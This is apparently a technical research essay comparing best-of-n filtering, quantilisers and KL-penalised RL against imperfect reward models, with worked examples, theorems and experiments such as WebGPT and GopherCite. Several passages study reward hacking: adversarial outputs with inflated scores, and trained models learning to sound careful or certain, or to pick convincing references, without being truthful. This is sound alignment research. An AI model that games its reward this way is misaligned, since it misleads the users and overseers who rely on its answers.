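A filter that passes any sentence scoring above 99 lets through about 10,000 ordinary sentences and the adversarial one, so it returns the adversarial sentence about one time in 10,000. Best-of-100 does about as well, because it can return the adversarial sentence only if that sentence is among the 100 draws.

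Under ideal training, the bad sentence has weight $e^{100{,}000/\beta}$, while the ordinary sentences together have a weight of about $10^6 e^{50/\beta}$ when β is large. The two are equal when

$$\beta = \frac{100{,}000 - 50}{\log 10^6} \approx 7{,}235$$

Below this value, the model produces the bad sentence more than half the time. But at this value, an ordinary sentence that scores 100 is only 1.4% more likely than one that scores 0, so the ratings have almost no effect.

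| Method | Chance of the bad sentence | Average score of the other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Filter above 99 | 0.01% | 99.5 |
| Best-of-100 | 0.01% | 99.0 |
| Training, β = 1 | almost 100% | 99.0 |
| Training, β = 5,000 | 99.8% | 50.2 |
| Training, β = 10,000 | 2.1% | 50.1 |
| Training, β = 21,700 | 0.01% | 50.0 |

No value of β makes training both useful and safe here. The filter avoids the problem because it gives no extra weight to scores far above the threshold. However wrong the scores are, a filter that passes a fraction p of outputs makes no output more than 1/p times as likely, and best-of-n makes none more than n times as likely. LawrenceC connected these limits to a theorem that quantilisers are the best possible choice for someone who wants to limit expected harm to a fixed multiple of the base model's, whatever form the harm takes.

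In this example, the developer can fix training by clipping every score at 100, so that the bad sentence counts as an ordinary sentence with a perfect score. Ideal training with β = 1 then produces it about once in 10,000 times, as the filter does, and the other sentences still average 99. Training on ranks, or on a reward of 1 for scores above 99 and 0 otherwise, also removes the advantage of an enormous score. The difference between filtering and training here comes from using raw scores, which a developer can change without giving up RL.

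Clipping only helps with errors outside the normal range of scores. If the bad sentence scored 99.9, clipping at 100 would not change its score, and if 10,000 bad sentences scored 99.9, the filter would return one of them about half the time. The frequency of such errors depends on the reward model, and heavy-tailed error makes them a problem for hard filtering too.

A real training run might also never sample the sentence, and the algorithm can only reinforce outputs it samples. Some versions of GRPO divide each score by the standard deviation of its group's scores, so a single outlier in a group of 16 counts as less than four standard deviations above average, however high its raw score.

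### What a real model has to learn

A filter scores finished outputs, but a trained model has to choose each token before the rest of the output is written. Suppose half of a model's proofs begin by induction and half by contradiction, and that 30% of the induction proofs and 10% of the contradiction proofs pass a check. A filter that returns only passing proofs returns an induction proof 75% of the time. To match it, a trained model must begin by induction 75% of the time, before there is a proof to check, so it must have learned how often each opening leads to a passing proof.

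In general, the ideal model multiplies the base probability of each next token by

$$\frac{V(\text{text so far} + \text{token})}{V(\text{text so far})}$$

where $V$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all the ways the base model might finish the text. Balasundaram and Rameshwar derive the same formula for their simplified models by working backwards from the last token. For a real language model, $V$ could be as hard to predict as whether an unfinished proof will work.

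Korbak and colleagues accept that a network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution. Training then aims for the closest distribution the network can produce, which may not give equal multipliers to outputs with equal scores. If it doesn't, the guarantee about average quality at each score no longer holds. Sam Marks's three-part model is an example.

The trained model also gets scores for only a small sample of outputs, and none for the prompts that users will send later. It has to generalise from these examples, and different lessons may fit them equally well. If careful answers scored highly in training, the model may learn to take more care or just to sound more careful. Both methods need the reward model to generalise to new outputs, but filtering scores each output directly, while RL also needs the trained model to generalise from the scores it got in training.

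Developers usually stop training before it converges. In the simplified training from the example about the Earth's orbit, this does no harm, because every stage is the optimum for some KL penalty. Stopping after twenty updates, for example, gives the optimum for β = 0.27. Real networks don't pass through these optima, because some features change more easily than others, so a run that stops early may have changed little besides the tone of the answers.

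The log-ratio for a whole output is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens, so software can apply the penalty token by token and still get the correct total. But if it averages the per-token penalties instead of adding them, longer outputs are penalised less for the same total log-ratio. An output with a total log-ratio of 30 nats would receive a penalty of 0.3β if it had 100 tokens and only 0.1β if it had 300. Training would then favour long answers for reasons unrelated to the ratings.

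Training with one β for all prompts moves the distribution further on prompts where scores vary more, while best-of-n moves it by the same amount on every prompt, as long as ties are rare. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and 3 on another. With β = 1, ideal training moves the distribution 0.5 nats on the first and 4.5 on the second, while best-of-32 moves it about 2.5 nats on each.

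This helps if a wide spread of scores reflects real differences in quality. But if the spread is wide because the reward model is erratic on unfamiliar subjects, training will change the language model most where the reward model's scores are least reliable. Buck agreed that the divergence can differ between prompts under RL, but saw no reason why this would make either method predictably worse.

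### Does RL stay close to the base model anyway?

Buck wasn't fully satisfied with an argument that relied on the KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that RL tends to stay close to the base model even without that penalty. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, either with GRPO and no KL penalty or by having it imitate correct answers from another source. They also ran a similar comparison on a robot-control model. When both methods did equally well on the new task, the RL models had kept far more of their earlier abilities.

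Their explanation starts with a reward that is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose the base model succeeds with probability $p$. For any distribution $q$ that contains only successes,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid\text{success})) - \log p$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $q$ is the base model's own distribution of successes, which is exactly what a filter returns. Shenfeld and colleagues describe RL as a repeated cycle of filtering the current model's outputs and fitting the model to what passes. They prove that, under certain conditions, this cycle converges to the distribution of successes closest to the base model among those the model can represent. If the model could represent every distribution, RL with no penalty would eventually match the filter.

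One of those conditions is that each round fits the filtered outputs almost exactly, with errors that shrink quickly. Small gradient steps don't meet this condition, as the question about the Earth's orbit shows. Suppose the base model answers only "Early January" 30% of the time and gives January with a correct account of the orbit 10% of the time, and both answers are right and get a reward of 1. Filtering keeps the 3-to-1 ratio between them, so 25% of the filtered answers include the account.

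Suppose a model has one adjustable number, or logit, for each of the four answers, and we train it by following the exact gradient of the average reward in tiny steps. Each right answer's logit rises at a rate proportional to its current probability, so the more common right answer becomes even more likely relative to the other.

| Share of right answers | Bare answer to full account, after filtering | Bare answer to full account, after training |
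|---|---|---|
| 40% (base model) | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 90% | 3 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| 99% | 3 to 1 | 58 to 1 |

When 99% of the trained model's answers are right, fewer than 2% include the account. Although the reward was perfectly accurate, training nearly eliminated the fuller answer because it started out rarer. This supports davidad's worry in the thread that gradient descent would collapse onto a few outputs before the KL penalty took effect, though davidad agreed that always exceeding a threshold while minimising KL divergence would be equivalent to filtering. LawrenceC replied that the developer should use a larger penalty if the outputs collapsed. In this small example, any KL penalty would eventually restore the three-to-one ratio, but a weak one would do so slowly.

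Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet another of the theorem's conditions, which concerns the shape of the set of distributions a model can represent. Their theorem also covers only success-or-failure rewards. With a learned score, a single output usually scores highest, so RL without a penalty would collapse onto that output if it fully maximised the score, as Korbak and colleagues describe.

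The experiments give better support for the general tendency. Training the model to imitate only its own successful outputs, which combines filtering with training, preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. Training on both good and bad outputs from other models caused about as much forgetting as ordinary imitation. This suggests the benefit comes from learning from the model's own outputs. Divergence from the starting model on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification task and 71% in the language models. These figures use the divergence in the opposite direction from the RLHF penalty, but on the image task the penalty's direction predicted forgetting almost as well.

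Later papers support this pattern but agree less on its cause. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that RL forgets less than imitation, but its simplified simulations show that the advantage can reverse if the starting model's outputs form a single cluster instead of several. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues theoretically that RL has this advantage because it strengthens every strategy that works on the training task, while imitation strengthens only those in the demonstrations. It also reports an exception, in which an imitation-trained Qwen model beat the RL models on a graduate-level science test outside its training subjects.

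*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) questions how well divergence predicts forgetting. Larger divergence correlated with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another. However, each correlation used only six data points.

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) most directly challenges the idea that RL forgets less than imitation. It found that imitation forgets much less with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. On a tool-use task, these settings lowered accuracy on the new task by about 1 percentage point but preserved about 9 points more of the model's earlier performance. In another comparison using a Llama model, carefully tuned imitation matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere. At least part of RL's apparent advantage may therefore have come from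 how researchers tuned imitation.

This dispute has limited bearing on the choice between RL and filtering, because filtering leaves the model's weights unchanged and so can't cause forgetting. These studies also tested whether models kept abilities such as coding and general knowledge, but not whether high-scoring answers stayed as truthful. A model could keep those abilities and still learn to sound more certain than it should.

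## What hard selection does when the reward model is wrong

Davidad's fourth premise was that filtering preserves the useful correlations in human writing. Filtering can't damage the model, but a strict enough filter can return mostly bad outputs if its scores are sometimes wrong. The strictness at which this happens depends mainly on how the errors are distributed.

### No output becomes more than n times as likely

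Best-of-n can return an output only if it turns up among the n draws. The chance of that is at most n times the output's probability on a single draw, so

$$\pi_n(y) \le n\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y) \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{n}[h] \le n\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[h]$$

for any measure of harm $h$ that is never negative. Suppose one of the base model's answers in 100,000 recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. Best-of-16 then returns such an answer at most 16 times in 100,000, even if the reward model always ranks it first. The limit applies to any way of choosing among the n draws, so it would hold even if someone had designed the reward model to do harm.

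A limit on KL divergence protects much less against rare harms than best-of-n sampling does. Best-of-16 moves the output distribution 1.84 nats from the base model and can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million output to at most 16 in a million. But another distribution with the same divergence could produce that output about 17% of the time.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed quantilisers around this kind of limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantiliser ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take. Its expected cost is at most $1/q$ times the base distribution's, so choosing from the top 10% multiplies the expected cost by at most ten. Threshold filtering is a quantiliser if the developer sets the threshold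 so that the same fraction of outputs passes for every prompt.

Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, but a weaker one for the same win rate. Best-of-16 beats a new sample from the base model 94.1% of the time, and can make an output almost 16 times as likely. Picking at random from the top 2/17 of outputs wins equally often, but makes no output more than 8.5 times as likely.

The forum post *when to use quantilization* explains why no other rule offers a better guarantee. If a rule makes some action 50 times as likely, the expected harm could also be 50 times higher, because all the hidden harm might lie in that action. Once a developer has chosen the largest acceptable multiple, they get the most utility by applying it to the top-ranked actions and dropping the rest, as a quantiliser does.

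The guarantee covers only rare harms that the filter might make more common. Suppose the harm is leaving out a safety warning, and 95% of the base model's answers already leave it out. A filter that scores warnings low could raise this to 100%, and a limit of 16 times 95% wouldn't prevent that. *when to use quantilization* argues more generally that if an action can have unlimited benefits and unlimited harms that the score misses, only copying the base distribution guarantees anything, because a quantiliser might drop the actions with the benefits.

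MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. When a filter chooses each step in a sequence, the limits on how much more likely it can make each step multiply. If an AI agent takes 20 steps and best-of-4 picks each one, a harmful sequence could become up to 4<sup>20</sup> (about a trillion) times as likely. Drawing four complete sequences and picking one keeps the limit at four times.

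### One draft in ten thousand

A limit that grows with n eventually stops being useful. Suppose one draft in 10,000 is worthless but gets the reward model's top score, and one in 100 is excellent and scores just below that. Best-of-n returns a worthless draft whenever at least one of the n drafts is worthless, which happens with probability $1 - 0.9999^n$.

| Draws | Returns a worthless draft | Returns an excellent draft |
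|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.16% | 15% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 460 | 4.5% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 90% |
| 60,000 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

Taking more draws makes an excellent answer more likely up to about 460 draws and less likely after that. At 60,000 draws, the filter almost always returns a worthless answer, even though the base model hasn't changed and a high score is still a good sign among its ordinary outputs. The fourth premise therefore holds here for moderate filtering but not for extreme filtering.

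A developer who knew how common the worthless drafts were could stop at 460, but developers usually don't know this, and the figure may differ between prompts. The sentence with an enormous score in LawrenceC's example did little harm to best-of-100 because each draw had only a one-in-a-million chance of producing it. With a million draws, best-of-n would return it about 63% of the time.

### Quality plus error

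A draft that fools the scorer completely is an extreme case. More often, a score is somewhat too high or too low. Let $v$ be an output's quality and $\varepsilon$ the scoring error, so that the proxy score is

$$r = v + \varepsilon$$

If quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and average zero, the expected quality of an output with score $r$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid r] = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\; r$$

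where $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ are the standard deviations of quality and error. This is the regressional effect from Manheim and Garrabrant's list. If the errors are twice as spread out as quality, only a fifth of any high score is real quality.

Harder filtering still helps with errors this large. The returned output averages 0.79 standard deviations above the base model's mean quality for best-of-16, 1.45 for best-of-1,000 and 1.91 for best-of-60,000. A developer could therefore filter as hard as the budget allowed without lowering average quality.

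### Light and heavy tails

That result depends on the tail of the bell curve thinning very quickly. Suppose quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, and the two add up to 10 for some output. A split of 5 and 5 is about 72 billion times as likely as average quality with an error of 10. High scores therefore come mostly from outputs that are both good and somewhat overrated.

Now suppose the probability density of large errors falls only as $1/\varepsilon^4$. Among outputs that score 10, one with average quality and an error of 10 is then about 17,000 times as likely as one with 5 points each of quality and error. The highest-scoring outputs are therefore mostly of ordinary quality with very large errors.

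The second kind of error is heavy-tailed. Formally, a distribution is heavy-tailed if $e^{ct}\,\Pr(\varepsilon > t)$ goes to infinity as $t$ grows, for every positive $c$, so that its tail is thicker than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved what this does to threshold filtering when error and quality are independent:

- If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential curve and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the outputs that pass goes to infinity as the threshold rises.
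- If the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently thicker than quality's, the average quality of those outputs falls back to the base model's average.

The second outcome is called catastrophic Goodhart, although filtering leaves average quality no better or worse than before. If quality had a thicker tail than the reward model's error, extreme scores would mostly reflect exceptional quality.

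A small example has an exact solution. Let quality be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let every error be at least 0.1, and let the chance that it exceeds $x$ be $(0.1/x)^3$. Half the errors are below 0.13, but one in a thousand exceeds 1. The correlation between score and quality is 0.96, so the reward model would look excellent in ordinary tests. For any threshold $t$ of 1.1 or more, the average quality of the outputs that pass is

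$$\frac{\int_0^1 v\,(t-v)^{-3}\,dv}{\int_0^1 (t-v)^{-3}\,dv} = \frac{t}{2t-1}$$

| Minimum score | Outputs that pass | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 55% | 0.72 |
| 1.0 | 15% | 0.91 |
| 1.1 | 5% | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 560 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 in 2,700 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1 in 850,000 | 0.53 |

A perfect output with the smallest possible error scores 1.1. Any stricter threshold selects for unusually large errors, and average quality starts to fall.

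El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) reached similar conclusions by a separate route in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*. They found that when errors follow this sort of power law, average quality rises and then falls sharply, and that among the top-scoring outputs a higher score can go with lower quality. With exponential errors, quality levels off. In the example above, average quality would level off at about 0.91 if the errors were exponential with the same standard deviation, and would keep rising towards 1 if they followed a bell curve.

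### The same errors under a KL penalty

RL fine-tuning with a KL penalty has the same weakness. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the base model's scores are heavy-tailed, a model can have an arbitrarily high average score while being arbitrarily close to the base model in KL divergence.

They construct such a model by making very high scores slightly more common. Suppose the chance that a score exceeds $x$ is $1/x^3$, so that only one output in a billion normally scores above 1,000. A model that produces such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves normally, raises its average score by about 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original model. If it instead produces outputs scoring above a million once in 100,000 times, its average rises by the same 15 points, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. The penalty therefore barely increases, and average quality hardly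 changes because nearly all the outputs are the same as before.

If error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the ideal trained model's quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens. If both are normally distributed, average quality rises by $\sigma_v^2/\beta$. So when errors are independent of quality, the outcome depends much more on the errors' tails than on whether the developer filters or trains.

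The theorem shows that bad models with high scores exist, not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty on KL divergence, both the score and the divergence would more likely keep growing, which might let quality grow too. They are more worried about training that holds KL divergence at a fixed target. Under that constraint, once a model can get enormous scores, it can gain more from making those scores more extreme than from improving its ordinary answers, so they expect quality to end up close to the base model's.

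Clipping the scores to a fixed range removes the heavy tail, as in the adversarial sentence example. But Kwa and colleagues point out that this can create a new error if real quality is heavy-tailed. For example, if a trading program's reward stops rising at a certain profit, the program gets no more reward for an extraordinary day than for a good one. If the reward also stops falling at a certain loss, ruin is penalized no more than that loss.

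### Errors that depend on quality

All of these results except the construction under the KL penalty assume that error is independent of quality. That is a strong assumption, and without it, light tails don't guarantee good outcomes.

Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample. Quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs with a quality between −1 and 1 have bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the reward model scores all other outputs exactly right. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But a score of 10 now almost always comes from a middling output with a lucky error, because an output with a true quality of 10 is far rarer. However strict the threshold, average quality never rises much above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but with these bell curves it works out at 1.)

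If the reward model were equally error-prone on every output, filtering would work better. A threshold of 10 would then give an average quality of just over 2, and stricter thresholds would keep raising it. Making the reward model more accurate on the best outputs therefore makes extreme filtering less useful, because errors no longer inflate the scores of the best outputs but still inflate those of middling ones.

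The result can also be much worse than the base model. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case where the reward model's error has the same average and variance at every level of quality, but its tail is thickest for the worst outputs. Expected quality then falls without limit as selection gets stricter. Language models could plausibly have a milder version of this problem. A rater can usually score a competent answer about right, but a false answer may look obviously silly or completely convincing, and the convincing ones get the top scores, as with the one draft in 10,000 that the scorer overrates.

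### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two public reward models produce heavy-tailed scores. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat roughly followed a bell curve, as did a smaller reward model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to interpret and included one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

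They also searched directly for high-scoring strings. The best one scored about 1.9 points above Llama's average, but Llama would almost never write it. A model that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from Llama and would gain only about 0.02 points on average. Filtering would gain far more at the same KL divergence.

This is reasonable evidence that these reward models lack the extreme tails that the theorems require, but weaker evidence that hard filtering is safe. A flaw that affects one draft in 10,000 would appear only once or twice in 16,000 texts. The measurements also cover scores, not errors, so they can't show whether the highest-scoring texts were good. Gao and colleagues had also found that quality falls under strong optimisation, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most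 likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, although better searches might still find heavy tails.

### What coverage makes possible

Instead of assuming a shape for the errors, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how well any method could do if it knew only how large the errors are on average. They measure the reward model by $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2$, the average squared error over the base model's outputs. They measure how well the base model covers a better distribution $\pi^*$ by

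$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}\right]$$

A small $C$ means good coverage. If 1 in 100 of the base model's outputs is good, and $\pi^*$ returns only the good ones in their original proportions, then $C$ is 100.

They proved that for any method there is some problem on which its average quality falls short of $\pi^*$ by at least

$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}$$

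provided $C$ is at least 16. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the average squared error is 0.0025. The reward model could then be exactly right about 399 drafts in 400 and completely wrong about the other one. If four drafts in 400 are good and the mistaken one is a bad draft with a perfect score, a fifth of the perfect scores are wrong. More sampling can't help, because nothing in the scores separates that draft from the good ones. The formula gives a minimum shortfall of 0.125 for some problem with these values.

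For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues proved an upper limit on the shortfall. With quality between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, it is

$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}$$

The first part shrinks with more draws because they are more likely to include a good output. The second part grows because more draws make it more likely that an output is selected for a mistakenly high score. This second part follows from the n-fold limit, since the average squared error of the returned outputs is at most n times the average for the base model.

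Even with the best choice of n, this limit shrinks only as $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^{2/3}$, while the minimum for any method shrinks as $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$. If the reward model's typical error became a thousand times smaller, the guarantee for best-of-n would improve about a hundredfold instead of a thousandfold. Huang and colleagues also found problems where best-of-n performs this badly, so a tighter proof could not close the gap.

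Drawing more outputs is the only way for best-of-n to find good ones, but a larger n also makes the selection stricter, which is a problem when the reward model is wrong. This matters much less when quality is simply right or wrong, and well-tuned best-of-n is then close to the best possible.

### A more cautious filter

Huang and colleagues separate the two jobs in a method they call InferenceTimePessimism. It aims for the distribution

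$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,\max\left\{0,\; \frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

where $\beta$ sets how cautious the filter is, and the software chooses $\lambda$ so that the probabilities add up to one. It draws n outputs to estimate $\lambda$, then accepts outputs at random with probabilities proportional to their weights. An output 10 points above the cut-off $\lambda$ gets twice the weight of one 5 points above it. Ideal training with $\beta = 1$ would make it about 148 times as heavily weighted. More draws bring the filter closer to its target distribution without making that target any stricter.

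In the question about the Earth's orbit, $\beta = 1$ gives $\lambda = 0.17$. The filter then returns the bare answer "Early January" 25% of the time, January with a correct explanation 18%, and July 57%. The average proxy score is 2.32, the same as for best-of-4 and the trained model, but 43% of the answers are right, compared with 38% for best-of-4 and 28% for the trained model. The improvement comes from never returning "I'm not sure", an answer some users might prefer to a wrong one. Pessimism doesn't correct a biased score, since a less cautious setting would return July every time.

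Huang and colleagues compared best-of-n with the pessimistic filter on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), mathematics and chemistry questions from the MMLU test, and competition mathematics (MATH). They used Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini as the base model and up to 8,192 draws. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy from the unfiltered model, with best-of-n before the slash and the pessimistic filter after it.

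| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 / +0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | +3.3 / +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1 / +5.6 | +7.6 / +14.3 | +15.4 / +18.4 |
| Llama-RM | +12.1 / +12.0 | +25.4 / +24.5 | +41.7 / +41.5 |
| ARMO-RM | +13.1 / +12.4 | +16.2 / +21.1 | +21.7 / +26.7 |

With OASST, the smallest reward model, best-of-n gave worse answers to grade-school problems than no filtering, and the pessimistic filter prevented this. With Llama-RM, the two filters performed about equally. Many of the differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the pessimistic filter, because the researchers picked its best $\beta$ but didn't tune the number of draws for best-of-n.

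### Average quality or win rate?

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, proved that well-tuned best-of-n is as good as any method, to within a logarithmic factor. This result and the one in the earlier paper, which Block also worked on, measure different things, so they don't contradict each other.

Huang and colleagues compare methods by average quality. Like Gui and colleagues, Sriraman and Block doubt that comparisons fix a meaningful scale, so they use the win rate, but they count wins by true quality instead of by proxy score. They also replace the squared error with $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, the share of pairs of base-model outputs that the reward model puts in the wrong order, because doubling every score would change the squared error but not this share.

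Average quality and win rate can rank the same methods differently. Suppose every base-model answer has a quality of 0.5. A method that always returns an answer of 0.6 wins every comparison with the base model and averages 0.6. A method that returns 1.0 half the time and 0.4 otherwise wins only half its comparisons but averages 0.7. Huang and colleagues' hardest problems involve a few rare outputs with very high quality. Missing these outputs lowers average quality a lot but hardly affects the win rate, so best-of-n looks nearly optimal by win rate even though its average quality is poor.

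The better measure depends on what can go wrong. The win rate seems suitable for choosing between two decent summaries. It is less suitable for medical advice, because it counts a fatal mistake as one loss, the same as a clumsy sentence. When answers are either right or wrong, the two measures agree, and both analyses support best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

In both analyses, too many draws also do harm. Sriraman and Block's bound on the win rate lost to scoring errors grows roughly as $n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$. If the reward model misorders one pair in 10,000, best-of-100 is fairly safe. But if it misorders one pair in ten, the bound is already useless at ten draws, because a win rate can't fall by more than 1. The theorem therefore guarantees little for a reward model trained on noisy human comparisons.

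Their remedy is to draw N outputs and return one at random from the top $1/M$ by score, where the developer chooses $M$ separately from N. This method is called a quantiliser, and the bound on its shortfall doesn't get worse as N grows. If one draft in 10,000 is worthless but outscores the good ones, and one in 100 is excellent, choosing from the top 1% returns a worthless draft about 1% of the time, whether N is 1,000 or 60,000. Best-of-60,000 would return a worthless draft almost every time.

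Sriraman and Block also proved that the pessimistic filter can do arbitrarily worse than theirs when the goal is a high win rate. But they still expect most developers to use best-of-n, because their own method only replaces the problem of choosing n with that of choosing $M$. In this example, a developer who picks the top 0.01% would return almost only worthless drafts.

### Adapting to each prompt

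*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) automatically adjusts how cautious the selection is for each prompt. The paper uses "heavy tail" to mean that many drafts score near the maximum, whereas Kwa and colleagues use it to mean that a few drafts have enormous scores. With scores scaled to run from 0 to 1, the paper models the share of drafts within a distance $u$ of the top score as $u^{1/\kappa}$, and calls the tail heavy when $\kappa$ is large. About 32% of drafts score above 0.9 at $\kappa = 2$, compared with one in 10,000 at $\kappa = 0.25$.

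When many drafts score near the top, strict selection gains little and may pick drafts that the reward model has overrated, so Best-of-Tails uses nearly linear weights, like the pessimistic filter's. When high scores are rare, it uses weights closer to the exponential ones of ideal KL-penalised training, to favour any outstanding draft. The software estimates $\kappa$ from the highest scores on each prompt. At the typical value of $\kappa$, it weights each draft in proportion to $(1 + r/2\lambda)^2$, which is between linear and exponential, where $r$ is the draft's score and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the filter favours high scores.

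Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails with up to 1,024 draws on mathematics questions, multiple-choice questions and AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, using a second reward model in place of human judgement on AlpacaFarm. As draws increased, the accuracy of best-of-n typically rose and then fell. The pessimistic filter avoided the fall but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails generally reached a higher peak than the pessimistic filter and didn't decline afterwards.

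The estimate of $\kappa$ can be unreliable with fewer than 50 draws, and everyday filtering often uses fewer. The estimate also depends only on the scores, so twenty excellent drafts and twenty convincing falsehoods with the same scores would get the same weights. The method can therefore limit the damage from scoring errors but can't detect them.

### Capping the reward

Training can have the same n-fold limit as filtering. If every score is between 0 and $B$, ideal training with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ multiplies each output's probability by at most $e^{B/\beta}$. When $B/\beta = 2.77$, this limit is 16, the same as for best-of-16. A developer who keeps the scores in a fixed range can therefore give ideal training the same protection against rare harms, although real training may not reach the ideal.

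Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, asked which scores within such a range produce the best outputs. They proved that, if the original reward measures what users want, outputs with rewards above a threshold should score $B$ and those below it should score 0. Each prompt's threshold equals the average original reward of the outputs that the new scores produce.

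Their example shows why exaggerating a preference can help. A base model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 point and the neutral one at 2. With $\beta = 1$, using these values as scores raises the neutral answer's share only to 23%, while scores of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%. The original scores were correct, but the KL penalty kept too much of the base model's slant.

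In practice, Wang and colleagues replace the sharp threshold with a smooth curve and estimate its position from ten samples per prompt. They tested this on two methods that use a reward to guide each token choice, not on best-of-n or RL fine-tuning. In one test with a Qwen model, the average reward rose from 3.26 to 3.40 under one method and from 3.10 to 3.37 under the other. Capping scores at $B$ did worse, with averages of 3.29 and 2.96, because it treated outstanding and good answers alike.

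These averages come from the same reward model that guided the outputs, so they don't show that quality improved. As a separate check, GPT-4 rated the new answers as equal to or better than those from the unmodified methods in about two-thirds of comparisons. That figure counts ties in the method's favour, so it is weaker evidence of improvement than it sounds. Wang and colleagues suggest using the same scores in GRPO but leave testing this to later work.

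## Experiments that optimise the same reward model both ways

In theory, the damage from filtering or training hard against a reward model depends on how its errors are distributed. Developers rarely know the distribution, but they can run both methods against the same reward model and judge the outputs by a better standard. The earliest comparisons used human raters as that standard, and several later ones used a larger reward model.

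### Early comparisons judged by people

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web and citing what it found. The model first learned to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. The researchers then trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons between answers, and used it both to choose the best of 64 answers and to train the model using PPO with a KL penalty. Raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to the imitation model's ordinary answers 68% of the time, and preferred the RL model's answers to those same ordinary answers 58% of the time. These are gains of about 0.75 and 0.32 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. Filtering the RL model's answers worked hardly any better than filtering the imitation model's.

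Nakano and colleagues suggested several reasons for the difference. Best-of-64 used far more computation per question, and its 64 attempts could visit many more websites before the reward model chose an answer. RL also needed careful tuning, unlike filtering. Finally, the reward model had learned mostly from imitation models' answers, with and without filtering, so it may have been easier for RL to exploit. A developer could reduce that last disadvantage by also collecting ratings of the RL model's answers.

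A few months later, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) reported a similar comparison at DeepMind. The 280-billion-parameter model, GopherCite, supports each answer with an exact quotation from a web page. Raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed both tests.

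| Method | Short factual questions | Requests for an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, first answer | 50% | 36% |
| RL model, first answer | 61% | 46% |
| Fine-tuned model, best-of-64 | 80% | 58% |
| RL model with filtering | 75% (best-of-64) | 67% (best-of-16) |

Filtering alone beat RL alone on both sets, most clearly on the factual questions. The results are less clear on whether RL helps a model whose answers will be filtered anyway, because each set had only about 120 questions and the margins of error are 6 to 8 points.

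Neither study matched the two methods' average proxy scores, so filtering may have done better only because it optimised the reward model harder. The raters' standard also did not guarantee truth. GopherCite was no more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, because a quotation can support a false claim. Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure rewards a model for picking whichever references raters will find convincing.

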